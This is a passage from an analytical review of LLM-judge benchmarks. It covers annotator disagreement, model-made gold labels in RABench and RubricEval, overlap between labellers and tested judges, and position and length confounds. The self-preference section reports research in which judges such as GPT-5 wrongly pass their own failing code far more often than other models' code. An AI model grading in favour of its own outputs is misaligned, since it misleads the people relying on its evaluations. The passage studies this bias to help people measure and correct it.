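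These annotators were choosing the better answer overall, so the result doesn't directly apply to criterion-following benchmarks. If the criterion is "be concise", two people who like different amounts of detail should still pick the 53-word answer. Naming a criterion should remove much of the disagreement about taste, so a larger share of the remaining disagreement should come from mistakes. That makes a unanimity filter easier to defend for PrincipleBench than for general preferences. This depends on how specific the criterion is, because "helpful" leaves nearly as much room for taste as "better".

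Pan and colleagues measured how much a verdict based on such broad criteria depends on who interprets them. MultiPref's annotators scored the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose an overall winner. The researchers applied the Pareto rule to one person's three scores to find a winner, and compared it with that person's overall choice. They then applied the rule to the average scores of the other three annotators and compared the result with the first person's choice.

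In 2,707 judgments, the person had a preference and both their own scores and the other annotators' scores produced a winner. The person's own scores predicted that preference wrongly 16 times (0.6%), while the other annotators' scores did so 780 times (28.8%). Averaging the other annotators' scores didn't cause this gap, because it was similar, at 29.4 points on 2,175 judgments, when a single other annotator's scores were used. Of the 80 people in the audit, 73 were better predicted by their own scores, and the other seven were predicted equally well either way.

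The disagreement must come from people scoring the same answers differently on the same criteria, not from weighting the criteria differently, because the audit includes only cases where one answer won under the Pareto rule. So even a label that requires no weighting of the criteria can differ from what more than a quarter of careful readers would choose, at least when the criteria are this broad.

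The 0.6% may make people's criterion scores look like a better explanation of their choice than they are, because those who have already settled on a favourite may fill in the three scores to match. The 28.8% mixes mistakes with differences of view, because the audit has no independent record of which answer was more truthful. It can only measure agreement with one particular person, which is how Pan and colleagues treat it.

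*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows that annotators can agree almost completely when the criteria are narrow. Its 38 experts, most with doctorates or business degrees, wrote difficult work tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each expert wrote the criteria for their own tasks, usually 15 to 60 per task, and decided whether three models' answers met each one, giving 7,347 yes-or-no verdicts. One finance criterion is whether the answer states that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating.

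For 1,127 of those verdicts, two more experts in the same field judged the answer again, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.912. This agreement is useful because the first expert had written the criterion and knew what it was supposed to mean. If the others reached the same verdicts without seeing the first expert's, the written criterion must have conveyed that meaning. The description of the check doesn't make clear whether the other experts saw the first expert's verdicts.

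The criteria had been through several rounds of editing, in which reviewers marked 41.4% of them as needing improvement. Only 3% concern style, and most of the rest are about whether an answer contains a particular fact or conclusion. The 0.912 figure therefore shows that people can label a criterion reliably after extensive work on its wording, but not how well they would do on one like "write warmly". It also doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones. Three experts can agree that an answer fails to mention the credit rating, even if a fourth would never have asked for it.

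### One label or all the votes

Most benchmarks reduce several votes to a single majority label, which removes some individual errors. If three people each err independently 20% of the time, their majority label is wrong about 10% of the time. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed more closely with the majority of three human coders than with individual coders, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 higher on average. Taking the majority of several models' verdicts gave a similar gain, which suggests that voting removes individual quirks from both human and model labels.

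Accuracy also requires a single label, and a criterion often has an intended meaning. If a company's style guide forbids jargon and one annotator in three misunderstands the rule, there is no reason to reward a judge for making the same mistake. A developer has to choose one policy anyway, since a chatbot can't both answer a request and refuse it. In that situation, whoever wrote the criterion would be a better authority than a vote among annotators.

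A majority label looks equally firm whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. If 60% of suitable annotators would prefer answer A, a panel of three will still choose B about 35% of the time, and two separate panels will give different labels 46% of the time. A benchmark full of such items would mark judges wrong for disagreeing with whichever three people happened to label each item. These percentages are the same whether the other 40% are careless or have a considered view, so vote counts can't distinguish carelessness from considered disagreement.

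Majority labels also make comparisons between models and people misleading. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two people gave the same answer 56% of the time. A language model matched the majority 72% of the time. The 16-point gap overstates the model's advantage, because the 56% measures agreement between two individuals while the 72% measures agreement with a group's majority. On average, 65% of people agreed with the majority, so a fairer comparison puts the model about seven points ahead, which is still a respectable result. The 65% also means that the majority label counted roughly one person in three as wrong about what persuades them.

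The alternative is to keep the distribution of votes and ask the judge for a probability. If seven people out of ten prefer A, a judge that gives A a 70% chance should score better than one that is certain of A. Accuracy against the majority label counts both judges as correct, but squared error favors the first. The first judge's average squared error over the ten votes is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the second's is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

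Reward models trained in the usual way are closer to the second judge. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels, and it strongly favoured one answer on pairs that divided the annotators, much as it did on pairs where they agreed. Training on every individual vote didn't solve the problem, but a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one did better. Its AUROC for telling divisive pairs from agreed ones was 0.16 higher, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also found that model judges on existing benchmarks consistently picked a winner on pairs that divide people, which penalized chatbots for asking a clarifying question or declining an unsafe request.

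Estimating the distribution of annotators' verdicts takes many annotators. With three votes, the observed share for a verdict can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. If the true share is 70%, the standard error is about 26 percentage points with three annotators, 14 with ten and 6 with fifty. Using fifty annotators for each of PrincipleBench's 487 items would require more than 24,000 verdicts on each of the two answers, though a benchmark could use larger panels only for items on which the first three annotators disagree.

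The result also depends on who votes. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one company judged the general, scientific and coding questions, and their scores clustered around clear preferences for one response or the other. Annotators from another company judged the multilingual questions, and their scores clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people to judge more or less firmly, although easier multilingual questions could also explain the difference. A 70–30 split in such data shouldn't be read as public opinion.

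Keeping the votes in a criterion-following benchmark is most useful when someone also finds out why they differ. Annotators can give a short reason, as they did for each preference in HelpSteer3-Preference. A benchmark's makers can also ask the same person to label an item again some weeks later. Someone who slipped will often change their answer, while someone who reads the criterion differently will probably repeat it. In the 2019 study of annotation suggestions, annotators similarly received 50 texts they had already labeled, mixed with 100 new ones, to check their consistency.

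The makers then know whether to correct the label or the criterion. Even makers who score judges on majority labels could publish the individual votes, since they have already collected them. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref originally came with only the combined labels. Their makers later helped release the individual votes, which made the work on diverging preferences possible.

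## Can models produce gold labels for benchmarks that test related models?

Collecting fifty human verdicts per answer would cost a lot, and even three per answer add up over thousands of items. Some benchmark makers therefore have language models write the labels and ask people only to check them. Yu and colleagues did this for RABench in June 2025, and Pan, Lin and colleagues did it in *RUBRICEVAL* in March 2026, where people checked a small sample. Only a few companies make models good enough to write labels, and their models are also the judges that people most want to test.

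### How four models ranked RABench's answers

One of RABench's 50 principles is that a response should be clear and concise and avoid jargon. Yu and colleagues paired the principles with prompts from RewardBench and discarded the original answers and labels. Ten models answered the prompts while trying to follow the paired principle. Four judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored every answer from 1 to 5 and ranked the full set.

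An algorithm turns the four rankings into one:

1. It takes one judge's ranking and finds the longest chain of answers in it whose order enough judges support. In the paper's example, "enough" means three of the four. A judge supports putting A above B if it scored A at least as high as B.
2. It does the same with the other three rankings and keeps the longest chain.
3. It puts the answers outside the chain at the bottom, in the order chosen by the judge whose ranking supplied the chain, and adopts that judge's scores.

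A judge who gives two answers the same score counts as supporting either order. Every judge has some ties, because there are eight answers and only five possible scores. If three judges score A and B equally and the fourth scores A higher, all four count as supporting A over B.

The paper's description requires support for every pair in the chain, but the printed algorithm compares only neighbours. Suppose the judges score three answers like this:

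| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Three judges support A over B and three support B over C, so the algorithm accepts the order A, B, C, even though only two support A over C. In a chain of four or more answers, there can be just one judge who supports putting the first above the last.

The third step can produce odder results. Suppose all four judges give answers A, B and C scores of 4, 3 and 2, while two give answer X a 5 and the other two give it a 1. No three judges agree on X's position, so X goes to the bottom, below C, which all four thought poor. If the chain came from a judge who gave X a 5, the gold scores put X first and the gold ranking puts it last. The two people who checked the finished rankings may well have rejected cases like this, but we can't tell from their agreement rate how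 many they missed.

### How RubricEval settles disputes

A RubricEval item has one instruction, one answer and one criterion, and the label says whether the answer meets the criterion. The instructions and criteria come from six existing benchmarks, and people wrote or checked all 20,685 of the criteria. For each instruction, Pan and colleagues had one of nine open-weight models, chosen at random, write the answer. The labels then came from a three-stage process:

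1. Four base judges go through an answer's whole checklist at once: DeepSeek-V3.2-exp, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark drops the criteria on which they all agree.
2. The base judges look at each remaining criterion separately and give reasons. If they now agree, the item joins the Easy set, which has 2,034 items.
3. Two arbiters, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the base judges' reasons and each give a verdict. If the arbiters agree, the item joins the Hard set, which has 1,452 items. If they don't, the benchmark drops it.

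Pan and colleagues compared these verdicts with human verdicts. The first four rows below come from a set of 506 human-labeled cases, and the last comes from a random sample of 160 items from the finished benchmark.

| Verdict | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All four base judges agree | 96.6% | 0.93 |
| Disputed cases: majority of the base judges | 69.5% | 0.39 |
| Disputed cases: o3, the best single judge | 79.9% | 0.60 |
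| Disputed cases: the two arbiters | 85.4% | 0.69 |
| Finished benchmark | 85.0% | 0.702 |

Arbitration clearly beats a vote of the base judges. Part of its lead over o3 alone probably comes from excluding the cases on which the arbiters disagreed, which are likely the hardest.

Agreement in the last row is lower than the other rows would suggest. If Easy labels matched people's verdicts 96.6% of the time and Hard labels 85.4%, the finished benchmark would match on about 92% of items. The observed figure is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 90%. The gap may exist because the 506 cases were easier than real ones. Half of them are answers that GPT-4.1 edited just enough to reverse the verdict on one criterion, and such answers are probably less ambiguous than ordinary borderline ones. GPT-4.1 was also one of the base judges, so it was grading text it had edited to fit its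 own reading of the criterion.

The 160-item result isn't reported separately for the Easy and Hard sets. If the Easy labels are 96.6% accurate and the sample had the same mix of Easy and Hard items as the benchmark, the Hard labels match human verdicts only about 69% of the time. The disagreements could also be spread over both sets, and some could come from human error. Pan and colleagues give an example where they consider the models' verdict more objective than the annotators'.

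### The same models on both sides

The appendices of both papers show how much the labellers, answer writers and tested judges overlap.

| | RABench | RubricEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tested judges that helped make the labels | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Tested judges that wrote answers | Probably GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B |

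GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 probably graded their own answers while making the gold labels. Yu and colleagues don't name the ten models that wrote the answers, but they say the writers came from six families, and their appendix describes eleven models. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, that list has exactly ten models from six families, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

Every judge tested in RubricEval comes from a model family that was also used to build the benchmark. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek models made the labels, and Qwen and Llama models wrote the answers.

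RewardAnything, the judge that Yu and colleagues built alongside RABench, has a less visible connection to the benchmark. They trained it on about 4,000 rankings made by a similar process, without the human check. Different prompts and a separate set of 150 principles kept the benchmark's items out of the training data, but the model still learned from labels with the same tendencies, including any that come from the algorithm.

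Overlap can distort scores because a judge can be marked against its own earlier verdicts, share mistakes with a related labeller, or favour answers it wrote.

### Agreeing with one's own verdict

Every label in RubricEval's Hard set is a verdict that o3 gave, because o3 was one of the two arbiters that had to agree on an item for it to be included. o3 also got the highest score on the Hard set, with a balanced accuracy of 84.8% (the average of its accuracy on items labeled "met" and on items labeled "not met"). In effect, this score measures how often o3 repeated its earlier verdict without seeing the base judges' reasons.

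o3's score may still reflect real skill, since it was also the best single judge on disputed cases when people wrote the labels, with 79.9%. Helping to write the labels doesn't guarantee a high score either. DeepSeek-R1 had also agreed to every Hard label, but it scored only 73.6%, behind Gemini 3 Pro (83.0%), Gemini 3 Flash (79.9%) and gpt-oss-120b (75.9%). It may have relied more on the reasons it read as an arbiter.

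The size of o3's lead is harder to defend. The model is 1.8 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in balanced accuracy but 0.4 points behind it in macro-F1, another measure that gives both verdicts equal weight. Correcting for even a small advantage from repeating its own verdicts would put o3 behind in balanced accuracy too.

For the base judges, the effect changes direction between the two sets. They agreed unanimously on every Easy label, so each should do well there. At least one of them disagreed on every Hard item, so their average accuracy at that stage could not exceed 75%. In an experiment on a sample of both sets, GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% on Easy items and 63.2% on Hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the full Hard set. Pan and colleagues present this as a sign of how hard these cases are for strong models, but the score is also low because they selected items that the base judges had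 trouble with. GPT-4o, which wasn't a base judge, scored 56.0%, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

Pan and colleagues concluded from the same experiment that judges do better when they check criteria one at a time. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% this way and 70.4% when it checked the whole list at once. But the benchmark includes only items on which the base judges disagreed when they checked whole lists, and its Easy labels are the verdicts those judges gave one criterion at a time. The design therefore favours checking criteria one at a time. Qwen2.5-32B, which made no labels, also did better with this method (77.4% against 69.9%), so the finding is probably true. However, the benchmark is likely to exaggerate the difference.

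RABench's scores can be compared with the same judges' scores on RM-Bench, whose labels this panel didn't write.

| Judge | Part in RABench's labels | RABench accuracy | RABench Kendall's τ | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Labeller | 82.5% | 0.65 | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Labeller | 80.7% | 0.61 | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Labeller | 72.8% | 0.60 | 57.9% |
| RewardAnything-8B | Trained on similar labels | 81.9% | 0.65 | 86.4% |
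| Qwen3-8B | None | 71.3% | 0.53 | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | None | 64.3% | 0.31 | 60.8% |

Qwen3-8B beat DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini on RM-Bench but trailed both on RABench. This could reflect an advantage for models that helped label RABench, or a real difference in skill, since following 50 different principles isn't the same task as spotting factual errors. Gemini's results need particular care because it scored below 40% on RM-Bench's mathematics and code pairs, which is worse than guessing and suggests that some of its output was unreadable.

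Training Qwen3-8B into RewardAnything raised its RABench score by 10.6 points. Some of that gain may come from learning the panel's habits. But its RM-Bench score also rose by 11.4 points, and those habits should help much less there, so most of the improvement looks real.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) make a similar comparison in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, although they were studying something else. In April 2026 they tested 12 judges on three benchmarks. Programs supplied the labels for IFEval, a set of instructions such as "use no commas", and for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests. HealthBench has no programmatic check, so they used the majority verdict of five models as the label. The table shows how often six of the judges matched the labels.

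| Judge | On the HealthBench panel? | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | Yes | 89% | 65% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 88% | 79% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 84% | 95% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 91% | 91% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | No | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 89% | 77% | 83% |

Members of the panel got the four best scores on HealthBench. GPT-5 matched the programs' labels at least as often as any other judge, but came fifth when other models wrote the labels. Qwen 3 235B came first on HealthBench but second to last of the 12 on LiveCodeBench.

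A panel member has a small advantage because its own vote counts towards the label. If five judges are each right 85% of the time and err independently, a member matches the majority about 2.5 percentage points more often than an equally good outsider. The advantage grows as the votes get closer, because one vote then decides more labels. The advantage under these assumptions is too small to explain Qwen's eight-point lead over GPT-5, so other causes must contribute, such as Qwen judging medical conversations the same way as the rest of the panel.

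### Sharing a relative's mistakes

A judge that did not help label a benchmark can still score higher on it by making the same mistakes as one of the models that did. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and ten of the labels are wrong because the labeller misreads a certain kind of criterion. Two judges each get 76 of the other 90 right. The first is related to the labeller and misreads all ten items in the same way. The second reads eight of the ten correctly, so it scores lower than the first even though it is more accurate.

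| | Truly correct | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Related judge | 76 | 86 |
| Unrelated judge | 84 | 78 |

The unrelated judge is better by eight points and scores eight points lower.

RubricEval gives some idea of how often different models fail on the same items. It tested four judges that were not used to produce the labels on both the Easy and the Hard sets. If their mistakes were unrelated to those of the base judges, they should have scored about the same on both. All four scored lower on the Hard set, GPT-4o by 28 points, Qwen3-235B by 26, o3-mini by 17 and gpt-oss-120b by 14.

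Hard labels are less accurate than Easy labels, which explains some of the drop. If 96.6% of Easy labels and 85.4% of Hard labels are correct, a perfect judge would score about 11 points lower on Hard than on Easy. The rest of the drop would then come from items that are difficult for most models. But if only 69% of Hard labels are correct, a perfect judge would score about 28 points lower, and the labels alone could account for all four drops.

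The arbiters' results also hint at shared mistakes. Suppose that o3 is right on 80% of disputed cases and DeepSeek-R1 on 70%, which is a guess. If their mistakes were independent, they would be right on 90% of the cases on which they agree:

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90

The measured figure was 85.4%. The two models come from different companies, but they read the same four sets of reasons, so a persuasive mistake by a base judge could have misled both.

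None of this shows that models from one company share more mistakes than models from different companies. Other OpenAI models did not stand out on the Hard set. GPT-5.1, which is newer than o3, scored 72.3%, and o3-mini scored 70.2%. Google's two models came second and third, although Google's only part in the labels was one base judge. If o3's part in the labeling had given other OpenAI models a large advantage, it should have been visible in these scores, unless differences in how much reasoning each model did were hiding it.

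The boundaries between model families are also unclear. Pombal and colleagues say that most models are probably somewhat related, because developers train them on similar data or on each other's output, and that there is no settled way to measure how related they are. They cite earlier work in which judges favoured models trained on text the judges had generated. One of the models that wrote RubricEval's answers is a cross between the Qwen and DeepSeek families, so a DeepSeek arbiter may have been grading text similar to its own.

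### Favouring one's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of its model family, more than they merit. A judge that passes most of its own answers isn't necessarily biased, since the answers may be good or the judge may be lenient with everyone. To account for both, Pombal and colleagues measure how often the judge wrongly passes criteria that an answer fails. They then divide the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

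On LiveCodeBench, where each hidden test served as a criterion, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to pass its own failing code than failing code from unrelated models (a ratio of 20.15). The ratio was 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and near 1.7 and 1.8 for the two Claude models. Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1.

The effect was weak on IFEval. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only those for Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

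GPT-5 would have a ratio of 20 if it wrongly passed 10% of its own failing code and 0.5% of other models', so a ratio that high doesn't mean that it usually passes its own bad code. It matched 97% of the LiveCodeBench labels, so it rarely passes failing code from any model, and the small rate in the denominator makes the ratio large.

Stronger models may also make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to catch. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately the 12 judges had graded them and recalculated the ratio for each group. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. In the remaining group, where the judges were most accurate, GPT-5 never wrongly passed its own code.

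This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not a blind spot particular to GPT-5. A model that fails to handle empty lists when it writes a function may also overlook them when it checks one. The judge would then pass its own bug without recognising or favouring its own work. The effect on the benchmark would be the same as with self-preference, but hiding who wrote the code would not fix a blind spot. Pombal and colleagues find that self-preference is associated with a judge's ability to recognise its own output, so blind spots are unlikely to be the only cause.

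On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself between four and five points out of 100 more than the panel's labels did, after allowing for its general leniency, which could decide a close ranking. Some of the extra points may be deserved, because both Claude judges also gave GPT-5 slightly more than the panel did, although most weaker judges marked it down. The panel can also hide self-preference, because it includes a model from every family under test. Pombal and colleagues say this makes their HealthBench figures too low.

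Self-preference can affect gold labels as well as verdicts. If GPT-4.1 favoured its own answers when it labelled RABench, it would score better by doing so again on the test. The three-of-four rule limits this because one judge can't decide a pair's label alone, but the rule counts indifferent judges as supporters. RABench's format may also increase self-preference, because its judges saw all the answers together. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they checked one answer against a criterion.

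On IFEval, a majority vote of five judges from different model families was at least as accurate as each judge alone and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Including accurate judges mattered most, and variety of families mattered less. Dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed also reduced self-preference.

The same worry applies to LLMBar's GPTOut subset, where Zeng and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had an advantage because it had written the losing answers. But self-preference would hurt GPT-4 on this subset by leading it to choose those answers. It would have an advantage only if it recognized the flaws in its own answers more easily than other judges do.

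GPT-4's scores show no sign of an advantage on GPTOut, which was its worst adversarial subset under six of nine prompts. Comparing GPT-4 with PaLM 2, a Google model, is more useful because it accounts for how hard each subset is. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 led PaLM 2 by 14 points on GPTOut and by 10 to 13 on the other three adversarial subsets. With the best prompt, it led by 8.5 points on GPTOut and by 12 to 16 on the others. GPTOut has only 47 items, so this comparison could easily miss an advantage or disadvantage of a few points.

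### What panels do well

Panels of models make it possible to build some benchmarks that people couldn't label at a reasonable cost. RubricEval's base judges worked through more than 20,000 criteria, and RABench's panel ranked long lists of answers. A panel also applies a criterion the same way from the first item to the last, whereas people get tired. But if the panel misinterprets a criterion, it repeats the error on every item.

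The strongest argument for using a panel of models is that its labels have been compared with people's verdicts. RubricEval did this better than RABench in one respect, because its two annotators gave their own verdicts on 160 items and discussed their disagreements, while RABench's annotators approved or rejected a finished ranking. But RubricEval's check covered under 5% of the items, and it measured disagreement without correcting the labels. If 15% of the 3,486 labels differ from people's verdicts, that is about 520 labels.

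Labels that are 85% accurate can still separate good judges from poor ones. A 20-point gap between two judges on RubricEval is unlikely to come from label errors alone, unless one of them helped produce the labels. A two-point gap between o3 and a rival is very weak evidence that the higher scorer is the better judge.

Benchmark makers can avoid the most direct overlap by not testing the models that produced the labels. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* comes close to this by using stronger models as labellers. Using stronger labellers works for studies of small judges, but not for comparing the strongest models, since no stronger model is available to label the data.

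### Relabelling without one family

A benchmark's makers can test whether a model family ranks higher because its own models helped label the items. They remove that family's models from the labeling panel, relabel the items and check whether the family's rank falls. The answers and the tested judges stay the same.

Any change to the panel alters some labels, so benchmark builders also need to remove other model families from it in turn. In a hypothetical example, OpenAI and Google models helped make the labels, and a third judge comes from a family that didn't.

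| Labels made by | OpenAI judge | Google judge | Unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full panel | 85% | 83% | 76% |
| Panel without OpenAI | 78% | 81% | 74% |
| Panel without Google | 83% | 77% | 74% |

Every judge's score drops two points when a different model family is removed from the labeling panel. When its own family is removed, the OpenAI judge's score drops seven points and the Google judge's drops six, so about five of OpenAI's points and four of Google's depended on their own family's labels. The OpenAI judge scores 78% and the Google judge 77% when each is scored on the panel that excludes its own family.

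o3 and related models may deserve the points they lose when o3 is removed from the labellers. If o3 is the best labeller, removing it makes the labels worse, and o3's own score will fall most because it is often right where the new labels are wrong. People can check this by labelling only the items whose labels changed, without seeing either the old or the new label. If they agree with the old labels, the family was getting credit for correct verdicts, and if they agree with the new ones, it was getting credit for its mistakes. If 20% of RubricEval's Hard labels changed, people would have to label about 290 items, which would take a few days.

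The relabelling has to start from the beginning, because the panel also chose the items. In RubricEval, GPT-4.1 helped decide which criteria counted as disputed, and o3 could keep any disputed item out of the Hard set by disagreeing with DeepSeek-R1. Removing both OpenAI models only at the last stage would leave items they had helped select. The relabelling would also need another arbiter, since DeepSeek-R1 alone can't form a consensus.

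RABench would take less work to test. Its makers already have each judge's scores and rankings, so they could rerun the algorithm on any three of the four judges without new model calls, and have people check only the rankings that changed. They would need to choose a new threshold, because three of three is stricter than three of four and two of three is looser. Trying both thresholds would show whether the result depends on that choice.

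## Can length, style or position give away the gold label?

Even if relabelling corrects every gold label, a judge can still score well by relying on a confound, such as an answer's position, length or polish.

### Which answer comes first

Many judges change their choice when the two answers are swapped, because they favour one position. If the gold answer is in that position more often, this bias raises their score. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 20% of items without comparing the two, and is right on 80% of the rest. It scores 74% if the gold answer comes first on half of the items, 78% if it does on 70%, and 70% if it does on only 30%.

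Shuffling the answers can remove this gain, but an impartial judge that is right 74% of the time would then get the same score as the biased one. To tell them apart, a benchmark's makers have to show each pair in both orders and choose a scoring rule that uses both verdicts. Zeng and colleagues average LLMBar's accuracy over the two orders. Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule for PrincipleBench, both-orders scoring, which requires both verdicts to be correct. They took it from JudgeBench, another benchmark for judges.

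The table applies both rules to judges that ignore answer quality. It assumes that the gold answer is longer in 58% of pairs, as in the preference data tested in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025).

| Judge | Average over both orders | Both-orders scoring | Same answer chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
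| Gives each answer a random fixed score | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 58% | 58% | 100% |

Averaging gives a judge that guesses at random the same score as one that always picks the first answer, while both-orders scoring separates them. Neither rule controls for length, because swapping the answers doesn't change how long they are.

The third row matters when a benchmark compares different kinds of judges. Most reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect them. If a reward model and a judge that compares pairs both reliably pick the right answer on 80% of items and guess at random on the rest, the reward model scores 90% and the other judge scores 85%. The gap comes entirely from the scoring rule, which requires both of the pairwise judge's guesses on an item to match the label.

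The two rules are closely related. On any item a judge is right twice, wrong twice, or right once. Items of the last kind add half a point to average accuracy and nothing to the both-orders score, so

both-orders score = average accuracy − (1 − agreement) / 2

where agreement is the share of items on which the judge chooses the same answer in both orders. Zeng and colleagues report accuracy and agreement for LLMBar, which makes it possible to calculate what GPT-4 would have scored under the stricter rule. The figures give LLMBar's five subsets equal weight.

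| GPT-4's prompt | Average accuracy | Agreement | Both-orders score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.2% | 90.6% | 72.5% |
| Rules, with its own checking questions and reference answer | 85.4% | 89.8% | 80.3% |
| Rules, comparing in both orders with reasoning before deciding | 83.0% | 97.5% | 81.8% |

The prompt with the best average accuracy comes second under both-orders scoring. The difference is about a point and a half, which could be chance, but the choice of scoring rule can decide a close ranking. The last prompt's agreement is high partly because GPT-4 has already considered both orders before it gives its final verdict.

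Zeng and colleagues also tested Falcon-180B, an open model. When asked to reason first, it chose the same answer in both orders on only 12% of items, so on the other 88% it must have picked the same position twice and been right once. Its average accuracy must therefore lie between 44% and 56%. That would look like random guessing, although a random guesser would choose the same answer in both orders half the time. The share of items Falcon-180B judged correctly in both orders can't exceed 12%.

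Position can also get mixed up with other features. In the first version of the test set in *Judging the Judges* (2026), the answer with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) always came first, so a judge that favored the first answer would have seemed to favor formatting. The revised set adds the same 50 pairs with the answers swapped. Suppose a judge picks the formatted answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives a 70% preference for formatting, with position adding or subtracting 10 points. The original design would have given 80%.

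### When the longer answer deserves to win

Length is harder to deal with because some criteria are partly about it. One PrincipleBench criterion is whether an answer leaves out key information, and the answer that does will often be the shorter one. Another is whether an answer contains repetitions, which are more likely in the longer answer.

Wang and colleagues don't report the lengths, so we can only guess the size of the effect. Suppose that the longer answer wins 75% of the 239 items about missing information or missed requirements, 25% of the 98 about repetition or irrelevant material, and half of the remaining 150. Always picking the longer answer would score 57%. A judge could also pick the longer answer when the criterion is about something missing, pick the shorter one when it is about something superfluous, and guess on the rest. It would score 67% without checking whether any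 information was missing or repeated. Preventing this would require balancing lengths within each criterion, not just over the whole benchmark.

General preference data usually leans towards longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that the longer answer was preferred slightly more often than the shorter one in every dataset it studied. In the data used for *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of whether rewording the prompt changes judges' verdicts, annotators preferred the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons.

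If the gold label favors the longer answer in just 58% of pairs, a judge that favors length can outrank one that doesn't. Suppose one judge is right on 90% of the pairs where the longer answer should win and 60% of those where the shorter one should. Its overall accuracy is 0.58 × 90 + 0.42 × 60 = 77.4%, which is higher than that of a judge that is right on 76% of both kinds. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* therefore reports accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair. Its corrected reward model lost accuracy on pairs with a longer winner and gained on those with a shorter one.

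Several of the methods tried in *A Long Way to Go* also made rewards less dependent on length, but nearly all of them lowered accuracy. The drop may partly reflect a loss of real skill, but if the test pairs had the same length bias as the training pairs, some of it may have come from losing the length shortcut.

An answer that covers more points on a rubric usually needs more words, so even a careful judge's scores would correlate with length. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between length and score among answers to the same exam question. But its comparison across the models that wrote the answers showed no bonus for length once the judge had a rubric.

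Long outputs can be hard to judge, and the difference in length within a pair can predict the label, but a benchmark could have either problem without the other. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) examined only the first, comparing four strong judges' accuracy on shorter and longer outputs in six datasets and using the average length of the two answers where a dataset had pairs. The relationship between length and accuracy varied by dataset, and accuracy wasn't always lower on longer outputs.

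### A cue that points the wrong way

The losing answer in LLMBar's adversarial items often looks more polished, so a judge that prefers polish does badly, by design. But a feature that reliably marks the losing answer also gives away the label, because a judge can pick the other answer.

One of the reward models that Zeng and colleagues tested, reward-model-sim from AlpacaFarm, did far worse than chance on three of the four adversarial subsets. The middle row of the table shows the score a judge would get by always choosing the answer this model rejected.

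| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward-model-sim | 68% | 18% | 21% | 60% | 26% |
| The opposite of its verdicts | 32% | 82% | 79% | 40% | 74% |
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 94% | 64% | 77% | 77% | 75% |

On Neighbor, the largest subset, the reversed reward model beats GPT-4 by 18 points, and on GPTInst and Manual the two are about level. The reversed model is not a good judge of instruction following, since it gets two thirds of the natural items wrong. The reward model does take the instruction as input, so its mistakes may reflect more than a preference for polish. Still, reversing a weak judge's preferences predicts the label quite well on these subsets. LLMBar's filter makes this more likely, because it kept the candidates that ChatGPT judged incorrectly.

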